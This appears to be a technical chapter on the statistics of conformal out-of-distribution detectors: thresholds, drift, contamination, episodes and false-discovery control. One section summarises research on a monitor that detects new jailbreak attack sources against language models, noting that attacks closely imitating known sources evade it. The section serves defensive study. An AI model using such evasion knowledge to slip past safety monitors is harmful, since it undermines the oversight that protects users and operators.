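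α + c × [ √(αL / (n × P(G))) + L / (n × P(G)) ], where L = d log n + t,

with probability at least 1 − 3 log₂(n) × e⁻ᵗ over the calibration set. P(G) is the share of inputs in the group, and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The formula therefore can't certify a particular detector, but it shows how the margin grows for rare groups. The quantity n × P(G) is the expected number of calibration inputs in the group, so a group that makes up 1% of inputs needs about 100 times as large a calibration set as the whole population for the same margin.

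### Should the rate be equal at every anomaly score?

Analysts can also group inputs by anomaly score. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for a network that sorts spectra of short-lived astronomical events into seven classes. One part of their system flags a spectrum when the classifier's confidence is too low for the predicted class, with a 5% target. A separate anomaly score combines 16 measures of how unusual the spectrum is.

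They divided the in-distribution spectra into five equal groups by anomaly score and measured the fraction flagged in each group. They then repeated the measurement with a separate confidence threshold for each combination of predicted class and group.

| Anomaly score | Flagged, threshold per predicted class | Flagged, threshold per class and fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0% | 4.9% |
| Second fifth | 0% | 4.8% |
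| Middle fifth | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Highest fifth | 17.6% | 4.7% |

The first method flagged nearly 18% of normal spectra in the highest fifth, which Sasli and colleagues regard as a failure in the range that matters most. But an OOD detector should flag more inputs there. If it flagged the 5% of normal spectra with the highest anomaly scores, all of them would be in the highest fifth, so the rate would be 25% in that fifth and zero in the others. To equalise the rates, the detector would have to flag as many of the most ordinary spectra as of the strangest, which would defeat the purpose of the score.

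The demand is less contradictory in ASTRANet because the flag depends on the classifier's confidence, and the anomaly score only defines the groups. It also makes sense if a flag means "do not trust this label" and astronomers mostly work with high-scoring spectra. But it is the wrong target for detecting OOD events, because it moves false alarms from unusual-looking spectra to ordinary-looking ones. The lower confidence threshold in the top fifth of anomaly scores also makes the test less likely to flag a real OOD event there.

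The almost identical rates in the last column are also weaker evidence than they look. Their standard deviation is 0.08 points, but sampling error alone should produce about 1.2 points in an independent test with some 330 spectra per fifth. Sasli and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each spectrum helps to set the thresholds for the other folds and is then tested itself. The random errors of the five sets of thresholds therefore largely cancel in the average. A deployed system has only one set. With 1,669 calibration spectra, each threshold is based on just 47 on average, so the realised FPR has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points.

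Guarantees are at least attainable for groups defined by wide bands of scores. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the output of an additional "audit" model to define groups for label coverage. Cutting this output at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives six overlapping groups, one on each side of every cut. With more closely spaced cuts, the guarantee comes closer to holding at each exact value of the output, but fewer calibration inputs fall between neighbouring cuts.

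### Class failures in vision-language models

The most detailed recent evidence on individual classes comes from prediction sets rather than OOD flags. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. They calibrated the models on half of ImageNet's validation images so that their prediction sets would contain the true label 90% of the time.

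On the other half, the worst class had coverage of about 20% under a single threshold. Using a separate threshold for each class raised this to between 52% and 55%. The remaining shortfall is not clear evidence of failure. With about 25 calibration and 25 test images per class, the lowest of 1,000 measured coverage rates would be well below 90% even if the method worked perfectly.

The result was much worse on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. Overall coverage with a single threshold was about 86% for all three models, not far below the target. But 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. Chance can't explain this, because a valid method would put almost no class below 70% with 50 images per class.

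The separate thresholds from photographs hardly reduced the share of classes with coverage below 70%. Their rank correlations with the thresholds that the sketches required were only 0.09 to 0.20. Sharma and Dutta also could not predict which classes would fail from the classes' accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs. Raising the overall target to 99.9% increased coverage of one model's worst class to only 31%, even though the average prediction set then contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

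These figures don't translate directly into false-alarm rates. A prediction set fails when it leaves out the true label, so its failures closely follow the classifier's mistakes. An OOD score doesn't use the true label, and a detector can accept an image that the classifier gets wrong. But per-class thresholds also depend on each class's score distribution, and the guarantee for an OOD detector doesn't cover changes in that distribution. In the audit, only recalibration with labelled sketches from every class substantially improved the worst class, raising its coverage to about 75%.

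## When calibration data do not match deployment

The conformal guarantee holds only while normal inputs keep the distribution that produced the calibration data. People install OOD detectors because they expect some inputs to change after deployment, and normal inputs often change along with abnormal ones. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner will send the detector unfamiliar images of ordinary patients. Other mismatches exist from the start, because the calibration set overlaps with the data used to build the detector, contains anomalies, or consists of many nearly identical video frames. Some of these mismatches raise the false-positive rate (FPR) and others lower it.

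### Harmless drift

Suppose a factory replaces a camera but goes on making the same products. The threshold τ stays where it was, while normal images now come from a distribution Q instead of the calibration distribution P. The total variation distance e between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. The inputs that score above τ form one such set, so

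FPR under Q ≤ FPR under P + e.

Averaged over calibration sets, the FPR is therefore at most α + e. With α = 5% and e = 3%, it could rise to 8%. More images from the old camera would not reduce e. The limit of α + e is a worst case, and the drift may just as well lower the scores and the FPR. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) note in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that Barber and colleagues analysed general shifts from the same worst-case perspective.

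The bound also holds if e is the distance between the two distributions of scores, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of inputs. This version is much more useful for images. If calibration and deployment use different cameras, and sensor noise alone is enough to tell them apart, the distance between the image distributions is close to 1 and the input-based bound is uninformative, even though the scores may hardly have changed.

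The same shift in scores multiplies the FPR by a larger factor when the target is stricter. Suppose scores for normal inputs follow a bell curve and the new camera raises them all by half a standard deviation. The distance e is then about 20 percentage points. An FPR of 5% rises to 12.6%, one of 1% rises to 3.4%, and one of 0.1% rises to 0.48%, nearly five times the target.

These extra flags correctly reject the detector's null hypothesis, because images from the new camera do come from a different distribution. They are false alarms only to an operator who cares about the products. *When to Trust a PFN*, discussed earlier for its threshold rule, aims to make the score reflect the operator's distinction. The method monitors batches of inputs to a tabular foundation model, a network that classifies the rows of a new table without retraining. It briefly fine-tunes the network's output layers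 to contradict their own predictions on the new batch while still fitting some labelled normal examples. On a normal batch these aims conflict, so the error on the labelled examples stays high. The method raises an alarm when that error is unusually low.

In tests on 14 datasets, the monitor had the best trade-off on harmless shifts among the methods compared. However, its proven false-alarm limit covers only batches from the original input distribution. Its tolerance of harmless shifts is an empirical result and may not extend to kinds of shift that the tests left out.

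### Reweighting the calibration inputs

If the operator knows how the distribution of normal inputs has changed, the calibration set can be adjusted to match. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction for this purpose in 2019. Each input x gets a weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of normal inputs at calibration and in deployment. The p-value becomes

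p_w(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs with scores ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

The weighted conformal p-value equals the ordinary one when all weights are 1. If the weights are correct, flagging inputs with a p-value at or below α keeps the average FPR in deployment at or below α.

For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes, but half of the normal images in deployment show night scenes. Each daytime image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Suppose also that 10 daytime and 20 night calibration images score at least as high as a new night image. The ordinary p-value is 31/1001, or 0.031, so the detector would flag the new image at α = 0.05. The weighted p-value is (5 + 5.6 + 100)/(5 + 500 + 500), or 0.11, so the detector would not flag it.

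Unequal weights also make the threshold less precise. A standard rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 360 here, so the threshold varies roughly as much as one based on 360 equally weighted images.

Obtaining the weights is the harder problem. One common method trains a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs and converts its output into an estimate of q/p. But the deployment inputs may include the anomalies the detector is supposed to catch. If they are common enough, the classifier learns to associate them with deployment and gives them large weights. An input with a weight of 60, against a total calibration weight of 1,000, has a p-value of at least 60/1060, or 5.7%, so a 5% test cannot flag it, however high its score.

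Weighting also fails when the calibration set contains nothing like the new inputs. If the old camera could not have produced any of the new camera's images, p(x) is zero, the weight is infinite and every new image passes. Weighting is suited to changes in how often conditions occur, when the calibration set already covers those conditions. After a change of camera, it is usually better to collect normal images from the new one and recalibrate, because this needs no density estimate.

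### Data used twice

The guarantee fails if the analyst calibrates on training inputs or uses the calibration set to choose the score, the network layer or the temperature.

An analyst might compute a conformal threshold for each of ten scores and keep the score that detects the most images from a known OOD collection. This favours good scores, but also scores whose thresholds happened to fall too low on this calibration set, because a low threshold flags more inputs, both in-distribution and OOD. Suppose the ten scores are equally good, their calibration errors are independent, and the analyst ends up with the lowest threshold relative to its score distribution. With α = 0.05, the average FPR is then about 6.1% for n = 1,000 and more than 8% for n = 100. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the scores are computed from the same inputs, so the increase should be smaller.

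A fresh calibration set removes the problem because the analyst makes every choice about the score without using the fresh calibration inputs or the new normal input. The score is then a fixed function, so its values on these inputs are exchangeable, however many alternatives the analyst tried beforehand.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* needs two calibration sets for this reason. During training, the method uses the first set to find the 95th and 99th percentiles of an anomaly score. It then creates artificial outliers with scores between these percentiles and trains the network to separate them from normal data. The first set therefore influences the network that later scores it. The method uses a second set, held out from training, for the final calibration of the conformal test.

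If there is too little data for another split, the analyst can fix a list of ten scores in advance and apply the binomial rule to each with δ/10, as for several target rates. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% probability that all ten detectors have an FPR of at most 5%, so the analyst can choose freely among them. The stricter thresholds lower each detector's average FPR from 4.1% to 3.5%.

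This correction covers only a list drawn up beforehand, not open-ended tuning. Such tuning is easy to overlook in published results. The main comparison in *When to Trust a PFN* used normal data and known OOD data to select a learning rate for each setting. The paper states that its false-alarm guarantee does not apply to that procedure, and it tests a frozen configuration separately.

### Outliers in the calibration set

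A calibration set collected from real transactions, patients or photographs will probably contain a few anomalies that nobody noticed. Anomalies tend to have high scores, so they usually raise the threshold, which lowers the FPR but also makes the detector miss more anomalies.

Bashari and colleagues quantify the effect. Let the calibration set contain n₀ normal inputs and n₁ outliers, and let F be the expected share of those outliers at or below the threshold. The marginal FPR is then at most

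α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F).

The test is conservative if F is less than 1 − α, meaning that outliers exceed the threshold more often than the target rate for normal inputs. Bashari and colleagues say this holds if the detector is reasonably accurate and the outliers are not adversarial. The test was conservative on all nine datasets in their experiments.

Suppose a calibration set contains 990 normal inputs and 10 outliers, and α = 5%. If 60% of the outliers score above the threshold, then F, the fraction scoring at or below it, is 0.4, and the false-positive rate is at most 4.4%. If the set instead contains 950 normal inputs and 50 outliers, and every outlier scores above every normal input, the limit drops to 0.1% at the same α.

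Contamination can also raise the FPR, but only slightly. In the worst case, all the outliers score below the threshold, so F = 1 and the limit becomes α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n = n₀ + n₁. With 50 outliers among 1,000 inputs, this is 5.3% for a 5% target. An attacker who added 50 inputs of any kind to 950 good ones could not push the average FPR above this limit, but could do much more damage by adding extreme outliers, which would make the detector miss real anomalies.

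Detectors lose the most detections when outliers make up a larger share of the calibration set than α. Bashari and colleagues illustrate this with the Shuttle dataset, using 5% contamination and α = 2%. In an idealised version, the calibration set has 950 normal inputs and 50 outliers, and a perfect score ranks every outlier above every normal input.

| Treatment of the calibration set | FPR | Share of similar outliers caught |
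|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% |
| Label the 20 highest scores, remove the outliers | 0% | 76% |
| Label the 50 highest scores, remove the outliers | 2.0% | 100% |
| Remove the 80 highest scores without labelling | 5.0% | 100% |

If outliers are not removed from the calibration data, the threshold is the 20th-highest calibration score, which belongs to an outlier. A new outlier scores above it with probability 20/51, so even a score that ranks every outlier above every inlier detects only 39% of outliers.

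The last row shows the risk of deleting suspicious inputs without checking them. The analyst guesses there are 80 outliers and deletes the 30 highest-scoring normal inputs along with the outliers. The remaining set understates how much normal data vary, so the FPR rises to two and a half times the target. Bashari and colleagues call this method Naive-Trim and report that it inflated the FPR uncontrollably on the Shuttle data.

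Their alternative, Label-Trim, is shown in the two middle rows. A person labels the m highest-scoring calibration inputs, for example the top 50, and removes only the confirmed outliers. The analyst then computes ordinary conformal p-values from the remaining inputs. Every normal input stays in the set, so the worst-case limit of α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) still applies. This depends on correct labels, because an annotator who removes normal inputs that look odd repeats the error of Naive-Trim.

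ImageNet's validation set is contaminated in this way: Rozumnyi and colleagues found that about 1.3% of its images are of unknown classes. The detectors accepted at least half of these images, so by the formula above, leaving them in a calibration set would lower a 5% FPR to no less than about 4.4%. Removing them would make little difference at that target, but it could matter at α = 1%, where the outliers alone could outnumber the calibration inputs allowed above the threshold.

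### Frames, steps and episodes

Consecutive video frames are similar, as are consecutive steps of a robot's movement. This dependence between samples affects how precisely the threshold is estimated and what the false-positive rate means.

A calibration set of 1,000 frames from five videos contains much less information than 1,000 independent images. If threshold exceedances have a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same video, the set is about as informative as ten independent frames, and the standard deviation of the realised FPR rises from 0.7 to about 7 percentage points. Adding more frames from the same five videos would hardly reduce it.

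The other difficulty appears even with a perfect threshold. Suppose a robot's normal episodes last 200 steps, each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm stops the robot. If the steps were independent, the share of normal episodes with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ = 99.996%.

If the scores of all steps in an episode rose and fell together, only 5% of episodes would contain a false alarm. Real episodes fall between this case and independence. In the pedestrian trajectories of Contreras and colleagues, for example, a 4% rate per step became 13.9% per trajectory. The per-step rate therefore doesn't determine how often the robot stops. Lowering it to 0.025% would guarantee, by adding the rates across steps, that at most 5% of episodes contain a false alarm. But this needs at least 3,999 exchangeable calibration steps and is far too strict if the steps are strongly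 correlated.

A better solution is to treat the episode as the unit of calibration:

1. Record N normal episodes that the network has not trained on.
2. Give each episode one score, the highest anomaly score of any of its steps.
3. Apply the usual conformal rule to these N maxima to get the threshold.
4. In deployment, raise an alarm at the first step that scores above the threshold.

A new normal episode triggers an alarm only if its maximum score exceeds the threshold. If whole episodes are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most α, even if the steps within an episode depend on each other. With 100 episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 96th-lowest maximum, and 4.95% of normal episodes trigger an alarm on average. The 20,000 recorded steps count as only 100 calibration inputs. New episodes must also be about as long as the old ones, because a longer episode has more chances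 to reach a high score.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also calibrates on whole trajectories but does not use the maximum. Its system protects a robot that plans with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. Several small networks predict the next state, and their disagreement is the anomaly score. When the disagreement is too high or the predicted state looks unsafe, a backup policy replaces the planned action.

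Seo and colleagues found that scoring each trajectory by its maximum step score set the threshold so high that the system missed too many OOD steps, because a single noisy estimate can determine the maximum. They instead use the 95th percentile of each trajectory's step scores (the 90th in one task) and apply the conformal rule across trajectories. This guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, a new normal trajectory has at least 95% of its steps at or below the threshold.

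The guarantee permits frequent alarms on normal steps. In a 200-step trajectory, ten steps can exceed the threshold without the trajectory counting as an error, and in the remaining 5% of trajectories every step can exceed it. On average, up to 9.75% of normal steps can therefore exceed the threshold. The limit rises to 19% for the task in which a robot arm plays the block-stacking game Jenga, where both levels are 90% instead of 95%. Seo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that any step above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD".

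Their calibration sets also show how expensive episodes are. They had 500 trajectories for a simulated car, 100 for a simulated robot arm and only 30 for Jenga on a real robot. With 30 trajectories and a 10% target, the share of normal trajectories that violate the limit has a 41% chance of exceeding 10%. (The paper's formula for this distribution uses the permitted share of steps where it should use the permitted share of trajectories. The mistake changes nothing in these experiments because the two are equal in every task.)

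The filter also creates a mismatch by changing what the robot does. The calibration trajectories come from the data collected for the world model, but deployment trajectories include the filter's interventions. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical assurance only for detecting unfamiliar transitions, not for the safety of the whole system.

### Several known sources

Normal data often come from several sources, such as different cameras, hospitals or groups of users. An operator can then apply the previous section's test against every class, treating each source as a class. The question is then what happens to harmless data from a source missing from the calibration data.

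*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies such a test on streams of prompts to language models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce a harmful response, and the test checks whether a stream of jailbreaks comes from one of the known attack methods or from a new one. The null hypothesis is unusual because the known sources used for calibration are all attacks and include no harmless prompts. Separate guardrails classify individual prompts as harmful or harmless.

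The detector, Persist-3, uses the model's internal activations. For each prompt, it computes a conformal p-value for each known source from a Mahalanobis distance. It then averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each source and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting source. It raises an alarm when this value stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 on four language models and eleven attack methods, leaving out one method at a time. They set the alarm threshold on validation streams from known sources, so the false-alarm rate per stream is an empirical result, not a conformal guarantee. With 1,000 prompts per stream, Persist-3 raised no alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source and raised an alarm in 0.6% of streams that switched between known sources. It detected 45.8% of switches to an unknown source,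 while a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%.

The test cannot distinguish a dangerous new source from a harmless one, because its p-values measure only how well the known sources fit. If an operator calibrated it on five hospitals, normal scans from a sixth could trigger an alarm just as a new attack method would. How often this would happen depends on how closely the sixth hospital resembles one of the five. Across the eleven attack methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the margin by which the best-fitting known source exceeded the alarm threshold. Attacks that closely imitate a known source therefore escape, and harmless data from a new source much like a known one should cause few alarms.

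Weighting would not solve this because it requires a density ratio that can be estimated, and Qian and colleagues do not assume that one exists for an unseen source. They suggest collecting calibration data from the new source after the alarm and adding that source to the known ones. The prompts that caused the alarm cannot be reused for calibration because they were selected for looking unusual. The paper proves a guarantee for prediction sets after this step but does not test the procedure.

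Mixing known sources also causes false alarms. Persist-3 requires the whole window of ten prompts to fit one source, so a window with prompts from two sources may fit neither. It raised a false alarm on 2.7% of streams that switched between known sources every 40 prompts, and on 61% of streams that switched every 5 prompts.

The chance of a false alarm also depends on the length of the stream, as it does for episodes. With thresholds fixed in advance, increasing the length from 40 to 1,000 prompts raised the share of single-source streams with a false alarm from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3, and from zero to 14.8% for the version that accumulates evidence.

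P-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent, even when the prompts are independent. If that set happens to have low scores, every later p-value tends to be too small, and a test that accumulates evidence across prompts will count the same error many times. Qian and colleagues measured this with a product test that should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of streams if the p-values are valid at each step given the past. With ordinary conformal p-values, it raised false alarms in about 18% of streams. Enlarging the p-values with the DKW adjustment, which allows for an unlucky calibration set, eliminated the false alarms but made the test very conservative.

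### What an operator can check

The operator cannot check the threshold on the calibration set that produced it, so they need fresh inputs from deployment that a person has confirmed to be normal.

The inputs that a reviewer labels to estimate the false-positive rate (FPR) in deployment must be a random sample of all incoming inputs. If the reviewer looks only at flagged inputs, the result is the share of flags that are wrong, not the FPR. The reviewer should also decide which inputs are normal without seeing the detector's output. For video or robot data, the sample should consist of separate episodes.

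The simplest check is to count how many fresh normal inputs the detector flags. With 1,000 calibration inputs, α = 5% and 200 fresh normal inputs, the measured FPR has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points if the calibration data match deployment. A measured rate of 10% would be about three standard deviations above the expected 5%, so 200 labels can be enough to detect a doubling of the FPR, but smaller changes need more.

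The p-values of the fresh inputs contain more information than the count. If the calibration data match deployment, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from chance variation. Too many small p-values suggest drift towards higher scores or calibration on training data, while too few suggest outliers in the calibration set or drift towards lower scores.

A common way to test whether the p-values are uniform is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The two-sample version compares the fresh scores directly with the calibration scores, so it accounts for the randomness in both sets. Comparing the p-values with an exact uniform distribution is a mistake because it ignores the randomness of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 fresh ones, that test would reject nearly a third of the time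 at a nominal 5% level, even when both sets come from the same distribution.

The KS test is also weak at detecting changes in the tail, where an OOD detector sets its threshold. If the FPR doubles from 5% to 10% while the rest of the distribution hardly changes, the largest gap between the two empirical distributions is about 0.05, but the two-sample test needs a gap of about 0.06 to reject at these sample sizes. The same change would raise the number of flags from about 50 to about 100, which is five standard deviations too high. An operator should therefore count the flags at the α in use first, then use the full set of p-values to look for a cause.

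The detector already computes a p-value for every input without needing labels, and a sudden excess of small p-values is a good reason to investigate. But the excess could come from normal inputs that have drifted or from a real increase in anomalies, and telling these apart requires labels.

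## Missed detections, rare anomalies and many tests

The conformal guarantee sets no minimum detection rate. Random flagging satisfies it, as an earlier section showed, but catches only 5% of anomalies at a 5% false-positive target.

### Why nobody can promise a detection rate

Magesh and colleagues point out that no OOD test can have a guaranteed detection rate unless the analyst has prior information about the possible OOD distributions. Calibration data from normal inputs provide none. The obstacle is a simple inequality. Let e be the total variation distance between the ID distribution and the OOD distribution. For any detector,

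detection rate ≤ FPR + e,

by the same argument that limited the FPR under drift. Ngnie (2026), in *CP-POL + PPI*, states the same result as a lower limit of 1 − e on the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. If e is 0.1, no detector with a 5% FPR can catch more than 15% of the OOD inputs. And since an OOD distribution can be as close to the ID distribution as we like, any promised detection rate above α would fail for some of them.

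Ngnie's main impossibility result concerns new labels. Suppose a new disease produces scans that look exactly like those of a known disease. The labels have changed but the distribution of scans has not, so e is zero. A detector that uses only the scan flags patients with the new disease exactly as often as patients with the known one.

A large distance makes detection possible, but a particular score can still miss the difference. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two scores. For normal inputs, the scores are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One test adds the two scores. The other computes a p-value for each score and flags an input if the smaller p-value is at most α/2 or both are at most α. The detection rates below are for α = 5% and three kinds of OOD input.

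| Mean scores of OOD inputs | Test on the sum | Test on separate p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 5% | 17% |
| 1 and 1 | 41% | 32% |
| −1 and −1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In the first row the two shifts cancel, so the sum has the same distribution as it does for normal inputs. In the second row the sum is the better test. In the third row both tests do worse than random flagging, because these OOD inputs look more normal than normal inputs do.

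Real detectors can fail in the way the third row shows. *The Signal in the Noise* trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood under the model as an anomaly score. The test set had 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN, and the 150 images with the highest anomaly scores all came from CIFAR-10. A threshold just below those scores has an FPR of 1.5% and catches no house numbers. Random flagging at the same rate would catch about 390.

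### Assumptions that would give a minimum

Ngnie also states that the detector is guaranteed to catch every OOD input if all of them score above some value and the threshold is below that value. This is true but hardly helpful, since it assumes the separation that the operator wants to establish.

The weaker condition is that, above some score, OOD inputs are at least λ times as common as normal ones at every score, relative to their totals. For thresholds in that range, the detection rate is then at least λ times the FPR. With λ = 10 and an FPR of 5%, the detector catches at least half of the OOD inputs. (Ngnie's theorem states a lower figure, about 34%, but the proof supports 50%.)

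Neither condition can be checked with normal data alone. Known OOD examples can provide evidence for one of them for inputs of the same kind, but the next anomaly may be of another kind. In *The Signal in the Noise*, a score that outperformed likelihood had an AUROC of 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for photographs of faces, using the same CIFAR-10 model. An operator who had tested the detector only on house numbers would have greatly overestimated its performance on faces.

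### A poorly fitted model

*The Signal in the Noise* also says that a poorly fitted model should raise the miss rate but leave the FPR unchanged, though it doesn't measure this effect. The paper's model learns to turn Gaussian noise into images. Running it backwards turns an image into noise, and the anomaly score measures how far this noise departs from the Gaussian pattern. If the model fits poorly, even normal images produce unusual noise and get higher scores. The FPR stays the same because calibration images and new normal images go through the same model, so the threshold rises along with the normal scores.

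A made-up example shows how far the detection rate can fall while the FPR stays fixed. Suppose that scores for normal inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for OOD inputs have the same standard deviation but average 3 higher. At a 5% FPR, the detector catches 91% of OOD inputs. If a worse model doubles both standard deviations and leaves the gap at 3, the threshold moves from 1.64 to 3.29. The FPR is still 5%, but the detection rate falls to 44%.

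The paper found that its model fit some ordinary CIFAR-10 images badly. The model left large patches of plain background visible in the noise, so these images got very high scores. Such images raise the threshold for all other inputs. An operator who monitors only the FPR would not notice the problem, because the false-alarm rate stays at the permitted level.

The paper analyses missed detections under the assumption that the noise in OOD images is Gaussian with the wrong variance. The miss rate then depends mainly on one of the two statistics in the score, because the other doesn't respond to variance. The result would be different for other kinds of OOD image.

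### When anomalies are rare

Most flags can be wrong even when the detection rate is good. Suppose a detector with an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 80% processes 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD.

- It flags 80 of the 100 OOD inputs.
- It flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, or 4,995.

Only 80 of the 5,075 flags (1.6%) are correct. Detecting every anomaly would raise this to just 2.0%, because nearly all the flags come from normal inputs. Flagged inputs are still 16 times as likely to be OOD as inputs in general, and a reviewer can find most of the anomalies by checking 5,075 inputs instead of 100,000. But a system that shuts down or calls a customer at every flag would be wrong 98% of the time.

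The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of flags that are right (detection rate 80%, FPR 5%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

Benchmarks are usually near the bottom of this table or beyond it. In the comparison of CIFAR-10 and SVHN above, 72% of the test images were OOD, so the share of flags that are correct in such a test is a poor guide to a deployment where anomalies are rare.

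In the example, half of the flags would be right only if the FPR fell to 0.08% with no loss of detections. Setting a marginal threshold at that level requires at least 1,248 calibration inputs, and the stricter threshold would almost certainly reduce the detection rate below 80%.

Operators rarely know the share of OOD inputs, but they can calculate a lower limit from r, the share of all inputs that the detector flags, provided that normal inputs have not drifted. The detector can at most catch every OOD input, so the OOD share is at least (r − FPR)/(1 − FPR). In the example, r is 5.075%, which gives a lower limit of 0.08%. This calculation is too sensitive to the assumed FPR to be useful for rare anomalies. If the realised FPR were 5.1% and the operator assumed 5%, the calculated lower limit would be 0.18%, nearly twice the true share.

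Ngnie also proposes a lower limit of this type, but the comparison in the printed formula is backwards for this purpose. The limit is positive only when deployment inputs tend to score lower than normal ones, whereas OOD inputs should score higher.

### Controlling the share of wrong flags

The false discovery proportion is the share of a batch's flags that are wrong, counted as zero if there are no flags. Its expected value is the false discovery rate (FDR). In the example, the proportion is 98.4% even though the FPR is at its target level. When each flag leads to an expensive investigation, an operator may prefer to limit the FDR.

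The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, which picks a cutoff for the p-values from the whole batch. With m inputs and a target FDR of q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Flag the inputs with the i smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its limit, flag nothing.

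Suppose ten inputs have p-values 0.002, 0.007, 0.031, 0.038, 0.13, 0.24, 0.41, 0.58, 0.77 and 0.93, and q is 10%.

| i | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | No |

The remaining p-values are also above their limits, so 4 is the largest i whose p-value is within its limit. The procedure flags the four inputs with the smallest p-values, including the one with p-value 0.031, even though that value is above its own limit.

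The BH limits come from an estimate of the false discovery proportion. If all ten inputs were normal, we would expect about 10 × 0.038 = 0.38 of them to have p-values of 0.038 or less. BH flags four inputs at this cutoff, so the estimated share of wrong flags is 0.38/4, or 9.5%. BH uses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q.

Whether BH flags an input therefore depends on the rest of the batch. If the same four suspicious inputs arrived with 996 others whose p-values were all above 0.1, the fourth limit would be 0.0004 and BH would flag nothing.

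Detecting rare anomalies also requires a large calibration set. Suppose BH with q = 10% flags 80 OOD inputs and about 9 normal ones in the batch of 100,000. The cutoff is then 89 × 0.1/100,000, or 0.000089. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so this takes more than 11,000 calibration inputs, and all 80 OOD inputs must have p-values near the minimum. With 1,000 calibration inputs, BH would need about 1,000 inputs to have the smallest possible p-value. The expected number is no more than about 200, so BH would almost certainly flag nothing, giving an FDR of zero but missing every anomaly.

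### Why conformal p-values work with this procedure

Because they share a calibration set, the conformal p-values in a batch are dependent, but only weakly. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal inputs is 1/(n + 2) if there are no ties.

BH works with independent p-values, and earlier theory shows that it also works under a form of positive dependence, where a higher p-value for one normal input never makes the other p-values less likely to be high. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this property if the normal inputs are independent of each other, of the calibration set and of the OOD inputs. BH then keeps the FDR at or below q times the share of normal inputs in the batch.

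If half of the batch is OOD, this limit is q/2, and BH is stricter than it needs to be. Storey's correction estimates the normal share from the number of large p-values, which come mostly from normal inputs, and raises q accordingly. In the list of ten, three p-values exceed 0.5. The estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 × 0.5) = 80%, so BH can use 10%/0.8 = 12.5% instead of 10%. Positive dependence alone doesn't make this correction safe, but Bates and colleagues prove it safe for conformal p-values. When anomalies are rare, the normal share is close to 1 and the correction changes almost nothing.

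The positive-dependence result applies to different inputs that share a calibration set. Magesh and colleagues note that it does not extend to p-values from several scores of the same input, which is why their combined test uses stricter cutoffs than BH.

For neural detectors, *A Provable Decision Rule for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) proposes a generalised version of BH that controls the FDR. BH needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so in *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu (2025) develop a procedure for inputs that arrive one at a time.

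### One calibration set for every batch

The FDR guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and batches. An operator who keeps one calibration set has the same threshold error in every batch. If the realised FPR is 6% instead of the nominal 5%, each batch of 10,000 normal inputs will contain about 600 false alarms rather than 500, an excess of about 10,000 after a hundred batches. As the operator processes more batches, the observed rate gets closer to 6%.

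This matters more for BH than for a 5% threshold, because BH often works with very small p-values. If its cutoff is at the fifth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores, the standard deviation of the realised FPR is about 45% of its mean. One operator may see far more wrong flags than the target allows, batch after batch, while another sees far fewer.

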